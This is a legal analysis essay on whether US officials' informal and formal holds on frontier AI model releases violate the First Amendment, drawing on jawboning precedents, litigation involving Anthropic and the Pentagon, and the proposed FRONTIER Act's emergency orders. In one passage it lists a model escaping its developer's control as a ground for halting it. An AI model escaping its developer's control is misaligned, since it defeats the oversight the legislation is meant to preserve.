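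## When voluntary federal review becomes unlawful pressure

Officials who have no statutory authority to delay a model's release can still ask its developer to wait. A court has nothing to review if the developer agrees freely, but if the developer agrees because it fears punishment, the request may violate the First Amendment just as a written ban would, provided releasing the model counts as speech.

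### Persuasion and threats

In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from corrupting books. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend obscenity prosecutions. A police officer usually visited later to ask what the distributor had done. Max Silverstein, who distributed paperbacks for several New York publishers, stopped selling the listed titles.

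In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the state argued that Silverstein, a book distributor, could have ignored the notices. The Supreme Court replied that people do not lightly disregard officials' thinly veiled threats of prosecution. It treated the notices as a prior restraint with none of the required safeguards. But it left officials free to consult with a distributor when they genuinely want to help him comply with existing law.

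*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same rule to a regulator with much more power. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which oversees insurers. According to the NRA, she told executives at Lloyd's of London in 2018 that she had found technical violations in their business and would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court unanimously let the case go forward. An official may criticize a group and urge others to shun it, but may not use the power of her office to coerce them into punishing or suppressing its speech. An offer of leniency can also be coercive, because it implies stricter enforcement if the company refuses.

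The Court found four factors helpful in telling persuasion from coercion, though it did not treat them as a complete list:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the person addressed
- whether that person perceived a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

The NRA's claim for damages later failed because the Second Circuit held in 2025 that Vullo had qualified immunity, since earlier cases had not made it clear enough that her conduct was unlawful. A developer that sought only an injunction would not face that defense.

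Coercion can be hard to prove in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pressured platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing, so it did not decide whether officials had coerced the platforms. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had started doing so before many of their contacts with officials. Each plaintiff had to connect a particular official's pressure on a particular platform to the removal of their own posts, and show that similar harm was likely to happen again.

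### What the June order says

Besides giving the government early access, developers in Executive Order 14409's voluntary framework "would be able to" ask whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, which depends on a classified test, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early unsigned draft would have made the government's review mandatory, and the draft that President Trump declined to sign in May gave the government 90 days instead of 30.

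In the text published by the White House, the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to what "this section" authorizes. It does not forbid agencies to require a license under another law, and a later clause preserves their existing authority. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the Commerce Department's export directive to Anthropic, issued ten days after the order, a stark contradiction of the order. The directive did contradict the order's assurances, but it did not conflict with the order's text.

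A court would probably treat the disclaimer as some evidence that officials did not mean to compel anyone. It would not be conclusive, since Rhode Island's commission had no power to compel anyone either.

### The GPT-5.6 request

Informal restraint began before the order. In the spring, Anthropic wanted to let more companies use an early version of Mythos to find flaws in their own software. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, thezvi writes that the White House refused and Anthropic complied, but doubts that officials had any legal basis for refusing.

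On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. The company said it was limiting the launch at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Semafor reported that the White House had asked for a release limited to government-approved users. Semafor's account goes further than OpenAI's statement, since a company can share a list of names without submitting it for approval. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

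The request did not fit the order's framework, which did not exist yet because the agencies had until August 1 to design it. The order's 30-day period also comes before trusted partners get a model, but OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6, and the public was waiting for it.

### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The White House says it finished the framework on August 1. Three days later it met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). It did not publish the document, and smaller labs were unhappy. On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in mid-October the framework was still secret and outsiders did not know which models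 it covered.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued the Commerce and Treasury Departments and two White House offices on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group wants the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies. Arthur Rothrock, whose company Legion had sued over the export directive, filed a declaration in support.

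The lawsuit cannot stop officials from holding back a model, and even if they lose, they may withhold properly classified passages. But the records could be very important in a later case, because after *Murthy* a plaintiff needs to know which official said what to which company. The framework might also show what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public document of a page or two. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they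 apply, as NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) points out.

On December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

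None of this makes a release depend on the government, so the accord is not a deployment condition. It could still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers and might treat a publicly broken safety promise as deception. The accord also says that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force has adopted a charter and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI.

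### Was the request to OpenAI coercive?

The White House made the request. It does not license software, but it can direct the departments that regulate exports and buy AI services, so this factor favors a challenger. Rhode Island's commission could only recommend a prosecution, whereas Commerce had shown two weeks earlier that it could take a leading model off the market in an afternoon.

Nobody has reported that an official threatened OpenAI, so a challenger would have to argue that the Anthropic directive made a threat unnecessary. The best evidence is David Sacks's public explanation that, before Commerce acted, Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw its model. If that is true, OpenAI knew that the last company to refuse such a request had received a binding order. The Center for American Progress calls the directive an implicit threat to every later frontier model. That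 is a reasonable inference from the sequence of events, but a judge would want testimony or emails from people at OpenAI.

How OpenAI viewed the request is less clear. Altman's post shows that the company did not want the delay, but not that it was afraid. OpenAI described the episode as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government, a phrase consistent with either willing cooperation or nervousness.

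The company could legally have refused, because no statute or order required it to wait. But refusing would have put its sales abroad and its government contracts at risk, and it would have needed the same officials' goodwill for its next model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects other companies' compliance with the voluntary program.

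On these facts, a complaint would probably survive a motion to dismiss, the only stage *Vullo* addressed. Winning at trial would require evidence that nobody outside the government and OpenAI has.

### The government's answer

The government would first argue that it may make requests. Presidents have long urged newspapers to hold stories that might endanger troops, and editors have sometimes agreed. If every request from a powerful official counted as coercion, officials could not warn a company about a danger only they knew of.

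The government could argue that developers chose this arrangement. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), and Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements. Developers also benefit, because the government knows about cyberattacks that they do not. In the September accord, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies committed to their controls whether or not the law ever requires them.

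That argument is strong for testing but weaker for delay, because a company that agrees to let officials examine its model has not agreed to delay its release until they are satisfied. The May agreements also came before the export directive, so they show little about how free a developer felt in late June.

The government's best argument is that its officials had a different purpose from Vullo's. She allegedly wanted to silence a gun group, while the officials who called OpenAI were apparently worried about hacking. If a model's cyber abilities are not speech, *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* do not apply, however hard officials pushed. Officials may also warn a company that they will enforce a valid law against conduct that violates it. Whether a warning about export controls was proper would therefore depend partly on whether giving foreigners access to a hosted model is an export.

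A developer that lost the speech argument would have few other legal claims. It could argue that officials lacked statutory authority, but the Administrative Procedure Act allows suits only over final agency action, which must settle someone's legal rights or duties. A request for voluntary review settles neither, and the president is not an agency under the Act.

### Why the company that agreed seldom sues

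OpenAI's delay lasted 12 days, too short a time for a court to decide the case. A lawsuit would have damaged the goodwill the company needed for a quick approval, and any ruling would have come after the model was already on sale. Anthropic did not sue over the export directive either. It sued the Pentagon, but only after sanctions that it says have cost it billions of dollars in business.

In *Bantam Books*, the Supreme Court let publishers sue over notices that a state commission had sent only to distributors. It reasoned that a distributor who loses a few titles has too little at stake to go to court. The developer of a hosted model receives the request and also owns the model, so no separate publisher could sue. The other potential plaintiffs are customers and people who publish weights.

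A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in June would have better evidence than the plaintiffs in *Murthy* had, because OpenAI itself said why it limited the launch. It would be harder for the customer to show a real prospect of another delay, which an injunction requires. The customer would also still need a specific connection to the developer. A business left off the list of trusted partners while its competitor was on it would have a stronger case than most customers.

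How officials choose those partners may be the easiest thing to challenge. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told The Register that a government role in the choice could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of officials approving the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that officials have done anything like this. If they did, the excluded group could sue over discrimination against its views without having to prove that weights or outputs are speech.

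Open-weight publishers have the strongest interest in suing, since a request to delay would stop them from publishing, and many have no government contracts to lose. But Allen describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers do not release their code. If that is right, an open publisher has nothing to challenge yet. A publisher that held back a model out of worry about unpublished rules could not sue on that basis alone, because the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) that a person cannot sue over a merely subjective chill. A publisher that received an actual request could argue that secret standards give officials the kind of unbridled discretion that courts forbid in licensing schemes.

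### Anthropic's case against the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons began in late 2025, when officials asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

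On August 27, 2026, Rita Lin, the federal trial judge hearing the case in California, sided with Anthropic on most of its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains that to prove retaliation, a company must show that its protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the government's decision to harm it. The government made this unusually easy to prove, because its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model and it complained in its own memorandum of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin also thought Hegseth could not have believed the company was a saboteur if he had just considered declaring it essential to national security.

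She held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the sanctions, and that officials had shown no urgency that would justify skipping these steps. She also found that the supply-chain label violated the statute Hegseth had invoked, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

Anthropic lost its claim that the sanctions violated the separation of powers. It also lost its claims against agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps. The separation-of-powers loss matters for release reviews because a developer would probably bring a similar claim against a White House official who held back a model without citing a statute.

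The Pentagon had applied the same label under a second law, which Anthropic had to challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington. The court ruled against the company two to one on September 25. The second law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the word covered only hostile or deceptive acts. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported, but that can hardly include her constitutional ones, since the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's advocacy, and that a hearing after the label was applied was enough.

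Both courts relied on the Pentagon's wish to keep doing business with Anthropic. The appeals court noted that officials kept negotiating after the company published its views on AI safety, so those views were probably not what officials objected to. Judge Lin noted that officials also kept negotiating after the sanctions, so their security fears were probably not sincere. On November 18 the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full appeals court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

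### What the rulings mean for release reviews

Lin's decision concerned public statements by Anthropic's executives, so it does not depend on whether weights or outputs are speech. Nor does it forbid officials to ask for a delay. Her reasoning would help a developer whose next model was delayed after it criticized the administration, especially if officials were as open about their motives as they were in February. It would do little for a developer that had said nothing publicly and only wanted to launch its model.

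The Washington ruling shows how the government would defend itself in a closer case. If a developer publicly attacked the review framework, declined a request to wait, and then received an export order, officials would say they acted on the model's danger and the company's refusal, just as the Pentagon said it acted on a contract term. A trial judge in Washington would have to follow the appeals court's approach, while a judge in San Francisco could follow Lin's but would not have to. The next California customer in Legion's position would therefore probably do better to sue at home than in Washington.

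The two courts' disagreement over hearings matters mainly for formal orders. Officials facing an imminent cyberattack would have a stronger claim of urgency than the Pentagon had in a contract dispute, so even Lin might let them act first and hold the hearing afterward. A developer that agrees to an informal request gets no hearing at any point, because officials have made no decision it could contest.

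## How bill drafters have tried to avoid these challenges

The FRONTIER Act would replace informal requests to hold back the most dangerous models with written orders that developers can contest. Representative Obernolte introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress enacts it first.

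Section 8 of the Act lets the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders against a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The orders can cover development and internal use as well as deployment. Relying on such orders avoids most objections to licensing, because models that nobody has found dangerous can go on the market without delay. The remaining objections concern how the Secretary may stop a model and how soon a judge can review the decision.

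### An emergency order, step by step

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must normally begin by notifying the developer and giving it a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The Act sets no minimum time for this, so an official might claim that 90 minutes, roughly what Anthropic got in June, was enough. If the danger is too immediate for any notice, the Secretary must explain why in writing and, promptly afterward, offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

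The Secretary may then issue a provisional order based only on a "preliminary determination" of danger. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. It must describe what creates the danger, what the developer may not do, and what would persuade the Secretary to lift it. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

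The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer, but must turn over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Act does not define "adequate evidence." The disclosure rule has no exception for classified material, so as written it entitles developers to more information than the wind-farm company got in *Ralls*, though a court might hesitate to read it that way.

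To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, it must apply them in a technical assessment and attach the result. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it repeatedly, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

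The table shows what happens if the department serves a provisional order on March 6, 2028, the developer waits until the last day to request a hearing, and the Secretary uses nearly all the time the Act allows.

| Date in 2028 | Event | Ordinary court review? |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | The provisional order takes effect | No |
| March 16 | The developer requests a hearing | No |
| April 15 | The Secretary's deadline to decide | No |
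| April 19 | The Secretary issues a final order, a day before the provisional one would lapse | Yes |
| April 20 | The developer sues in Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| April 30 | The court's deadline to set a schedule | Yes |
| July 18 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | Yes |

A developer that requested a hearing on March 7 would have a decision by April 6, and the provisional order would lapse a week after the decision. The developer could also apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. The Secretary must lift any part of an order that is no longer necessary to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk. This requirement helps the government argue that its orders are no broader than they need to be. For example, an order might bar a developer from publishing a model's weights but let it offer hosted access with certain safeguards.

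### How it compares with the rules for speech licenses

If releasing a model is not speech, this procedure is probably fair enough. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials shut down a dangerous mining operation immediately and hear from the operator later. But that law required officials to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, so a developer could still argue that the FRONTIER Act's procedure is too slow.

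If releasing a model is speech, section 8 is much better than S. 2938, which has no deadline for testing and no stated grounds for holding a model back. But section 8 does not meet the requirement in *Freedman* that a censor go to court promptly and prove its case. The Secretary never has to go to court to keep a model off the market, so the developer must sue, and in the example it cannot sue under the ordinary rules until 44 days after the order. When the Supreme Court read time limits into the law on importing obscene material, it gave the government 14 days to start a case.

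Many disputes would end before any court could hear them. The Commerce Department's June order kept Fable 5 offline for 19 days, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 for 12 days at the government's request. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last longer than either period, and the Act allows no ordinary court review of the order if the Secretary withdraws it or lets it lapse without issuing a final one.

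That would be hard to defend in a speech case. In *National Socialist Party of America v. Village of Skokie* (1977), an Illinois judge had forbidden a Nazi group to march in uniform or distribute hateful literature, and the state's higher courts refused to suspend the injunction while the group appealed. The Supreme Court held that a state that restrains speech this way must provide immediate appellate review or allow the speech in the meantime. Under section 8, an official could impose a similar restraint for six weeks without a judge's order.

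The standard for issuing an order is also less demanding than the word "imminent" suggests. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk," which does not require the harm to be near. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon three years from now arguably presents that risk today. Justice Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case, however, requires the damage itself to be immediate. A judge could read "imminent" more strictly to protect the Act from a First Amendment challenge, but the definition makes that difficult.

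Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order also applies to any modified version of the model and to any later model trained largely on its outputs. This prevents a developer from evading an order by making a trivial change and renaming the model, but it also means the order covers a version that the developer has fixed. The developer would have to ask the Secretary to lift the order before releasing the fixed version, so the emergency system becomes a licensing system for that model. The 14-day deadline is reasonable, but a developer refused during the provisional period still cannot seek ordinary court review.

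The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts with them. It does not bind someone who downloaded the weights before the order and runs them independently. The order is therefore useful against an open-weight model mainly before publication, when the First Amendment objection is strongest.

### Gaps in the court-review provisions

A saving clause in the FRONTIER Act allows a court to hear a claim that "this section, or the structure or authority of the Secretary under this Act," violates the Constitution, even before a final order. The wording suits the kind of claim in *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let companies go directly to court to argue that an agency's structure was unconstitutional.

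The clause fits some First Amendment claims better than others. A developer could use it to argue that section 8 is invalid because the section allows restraints on speech without prompt court review. A developer could instead accept that section 8 is generally valid but argue that the Secretary used it to punish the company for its model's answers about the president. The government would reply that this claim challenges an order, not "this section." The developer could answer that section 8 is unconstitutional as applied to the company.

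A judge would probably accept the developer's reading. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to read a statute as barring constitutional claims because Congress had not made that intention clear. But the developer would lose days arguing about the clause. Congress could settle the question by adding the words "or any order issued under it."

The saving clause also weakens the Act's requirement that challenges to emergency orders go to one court in Washington, D.C. Because the clause overrides the whole subsection on court review, a developer could argue that it may bring its constitutional claims in California.

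Once a final order exists, the judge may set it aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. In a dispute about evidence, the judge asks whether the Secretary considered the relevant facts and reasoned sensibly from them, not whether the Secretary was right. A developer can also argue that the order is unlawful because it violates the First Amendment, and judges decide constitutional questions for themselves. But the developer would have to show that the order is invalid, whereas *Freedman* would require the government to justify it.

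Disobeying an order to test its validity would be reckless, because the penalty is up to $10 million a day and a willful violation can bring up to 10 years in prison. The Act does not let a developer argue in those proceedings that a final order was invalid. That rule is probably acceptable, since the developer could have sued earlier. A prosecution for violating a provisional order would be much harder to justify, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987) that the government may not use an official's order to prove a crime if the defendant never had a meaningful chance to have a court review it.

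Finally, the Act lacks a severability clause, a provision telling courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down part of it. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a Canary Institute commentary, raises the concern that a court might strike down the federal reporting duties but keep the provision that blocks similar state laws, leaving neither level of government with rules. Courts generally try to save the valid parts of a statute even without a severability clause, so its absence does not put the whole Act at risk. But an ordinary severability clause would make the outcome the Canary Institute describes more likely. The Act needs a sentence providing that the limits on state law end if the federal duties end.

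Section 8 has a similar problem. If a court struck down the Secretary's power to issue orders but kept the clause that makes section 8 the only way to restrain a model, no federal official could act against an imminent catastrophe. A judge would probably conclude that Congress meant neither provision to survive without the other, but the Act should make that explicit.

### Binding the president

The exclusivity clause bars any federal official, "including the President," from limiting a developer's model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, except through section 8. Officials may not use another statute for that purpose unless it expressly refers to section 8. If they do, their action is unenforceable and the developer may sue.

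The leading case on limits to presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Congress had considered giving presidents that power in 1947 and decided against it. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to seize the mills.

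Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and uncertain when Congress has been silent. It is lowest when the president acts against Congress's will, because the president can then rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot take away.

If the White House demanded today that a developer delay a model, without any statute behind it, the demand would fall in the uncertain middle category. If the FRONTIER Act became law, the president's authority to make the same demand would be weakest when the demand rested on imminent catastrophic risk. The president could still claim a power as commander in chief to stop an attack on the country. But Congress plainly may regulate what American companies sell, and the steel case also arose in wartime. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court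 upheld a president's defiance of a foreign affairs statute, but it did so because it held that the power to recognize foreign governments belongs to the president alone.

The ban on using other statutes blocks a kind of argument the executive branch has made before. A 1978 law made certain procedures the "exclusive means" of wiretapping for foreign intelligence. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration wiretapped some international calls without following those procedures, arguing that Congress had implicitly allowed this by authorizing military force. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could not make a similar argument from export law or the Defense Production Act, because neither refers to section 8. A later Congress could still change the rule, since no Congress can bind the next one.

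Officials could more easily evade the clause by giving a different reason for their actions. It covers only actions that officials take, wholly or in substantial part, because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official in Secretary Lutnick's position could say he was worried about foreign spies, or about cyberattacks that would cause $200 million in damage, well below the Act's threshold of $1 billion. The clause would then not apply, and a court would have to decide whether export law allowed the order. Because the Act restrains officials most when they claim the gravest danger, it gives them a reason to claim a smaller one. A developer could show officials' real motive by citing their other statements, such as David Sacks's description of Fable 5's output as a working cyber weapon.

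The clause could also apply to informal pressure, because it covers "any action" whose purpose or effect is to limit a model. A developer suing over a request like the one to OpenAI would not have to show final agency action. But the Act lets only the targeted developer sue under this clause, so a customer such as Legion could not.

Congress would also have to reconcile the clause with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order shutdowns. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu wants the act passed before this Congress ends. If Congress passed both bills without a cross-reference, a developer could argue that section 8 made the department's orders unenforceable in the worst emergencies.

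### Other ways to avoid a license

Most of the FRONTIER Act relies on reporting. Every developer of a covered model must publish a report on the model's abilities and risks before or when it deploys the model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The developer does not have to wait for anyone to read the report. If it publishes nothing, the government can seek a fine of up to $1 million a day afterward, but the model stays available. This largely removes the prior restraint objection. However, developers have a stronger compelled speech claim than they would against S. 2938, because they must address the public and, according to the summary, publish risk assessments as well as plain facts.

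The U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 relies on testing without a passing score and on a seven-year limit for the program. An end date does not excuse a First Amendment violation in the meantime, but it makes a court more likely to accept Congress's early predictions about a new technology, since Congress must look at the evidence again to renew the program. The bill mistakenly applies the end date to the program but not to the duty to participate or the bar on deployment. Once the program closed, nobody could participate, yet the bar would still be law. A court would almost certainly refuse to enforce the bar then, but Congress should give all three provisions the same end date.

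Senator Blackburn included a similar program in a much larger draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act of 2026. The three sections of its Title VI have the same headings as the sections of S. 2938 on definitions, the duty to participate and the evaluation program. Unlike S. 2938, the draft has a severability clause, which would help the other 16 titles survive if a court struck down the testing program.

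Combining the program with so many other subjects could help a developer argue that Congress cared about what models say. The draft's stated aims include stopping censorship, and other titles cover chatbots' duties to their users and audits for bias. The argument would not be strong, since large bills often contain unrelated parts, but drafters of a testing law have little reason to invite it. S. 2938 is easier to defend as a neutral measure for gathering data.

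Anthropic has privately given members of Congress a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let only the Commerce Department act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The casualty and damage thresholds match those in the FRONTIER Act.

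Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its models hard to stop, but its design fits *Freedman* far better than section 8 does, because the government must go to court before it restrains anyone. This can be quick, since a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and without hearing from the other side if the danger is urgent enough. Such an order lasts up to 14 days, with one possible extension, while the parties prepare for a fuller hearing. Congress could amend section 8 along these lines by letting the Secretary act alone for, say, three days and then requiring a judge's approval.

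The shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act depends on a "covered incident," which must occur outside structured testing, Broadband Breakfast reports. The government would be responding to something a model had done, not predicting what it might do, so the bill looks more like ordinary safety enforcement than censorship. However, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. It might not have applied to the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because that incident began during an internal OpenAI test of an unreleased model.

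### What the sponsors have and have not said

In the main documents on the bill, the sponsors have not explained section 8 as a response to *Freedman* and *Youngstown*, though its deadlines, burden of proof and limit on the president could be read that way. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists these features without mentioning the First Amendment or giving a constitutional reason for them. Ripon Advance quoted Obernolte as saying that the Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead in AI.

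The saving clause shows that the drafters expected constitutional lawsuits, and its reference to the Secretary's "structure or authority" suggests they were thinking more about the separation of powers than about speech. Congress introduced the exclusivity clause a few weeks after the Fable 5 order, and the Canary Institute guesses that Congress wanted to take back some control from the executive branch. That is plausible, but deadlines and hearings are also common in safety laws unrelated to speech.

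An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, expressly mentioned free speech. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, it would have ordered a study of how the government pressures AI companies to moderate content or limit expression. The study would also have recommended ways for people to seek redress for unlawful censorship. The sponsors left this provision out of the FRONTIER Act. The study would have addressed pressure over content, not the government's power to hold back a model.

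The purpose section of S. 2938 helps the government argue that the law is content-neutral, whether or not the sponsors intended this.

### Scholars' advice and what each device costs

Vagle sensibly advises building First Amendment protections, such as deadlines and prompt court review, into any licensing system for weights. Without them, a court may block the system just when officials need it if weights turn out to be speech. If weights turn out not to be speech, the protections will only have caused officials some unnecessary work.

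Mark and Scher advise Congress to pass a new statute, because agencies cannot safely base a licensing system on existing ones, and warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the problem of speed. Its regulations must go through public comment, but the Secretary can issue an emergency order before the department has published any methods for judging risk. The first orders could therefore be issued quickly, but they would also be the hardest to defend, because no published method would limit officials' discretion.

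They also recommend that Congress define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Under the due process cases, broad official discretion weakens a developer's claim to a hearing, but the Supreme Court rejected such discretion in *Lakewood*, a speech case. Congress would do better to set definite criteria and accept that developers will be entitled to a hearing on whether they meet them.

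Each device makes the law easier to defend by giving up some safety or speed.

| Device | Objection it weakens | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports at launch (FRONTIER Act) | Prior restraint | Officials may learn of a danger only when the weights are already public |
| Testing without a passing score (S. 2938) | Officials judging what models say | Officials cannot stop a model because it did badly |
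| Seven-year end date (S. 2938) | A lasting burden based on early predictions | Testing may stop when models are far more capable |
| Short, renewable orders (FRONTIER Act) | Indefinite delay | Officials must prove the danger again every 90 days |
| A judge's order first (Anthropic's draft) | Restraint without court review | Officials must prepare evidence before they can act |
| Shutdown after an incident (AI Kill Switch Act) | Restraint based on prediction | The harm may already have begun |

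The drawbacks are greatest for open-weight models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can lawfully publish its risk report and its weights at the same moment, so the Secretary may have no chance to issue an effective order. Congress could require developers to send the report to the department 30 days before publishing weights, and let them publish on the 31st day unless a judge had ordered otherwise. That would give officials time to act while limiting the delay. But it would also make every open-weight publisher wait, including those whose models nobody considers dangerous, and if weights are speech, the government would again have to defend a prior restraint.
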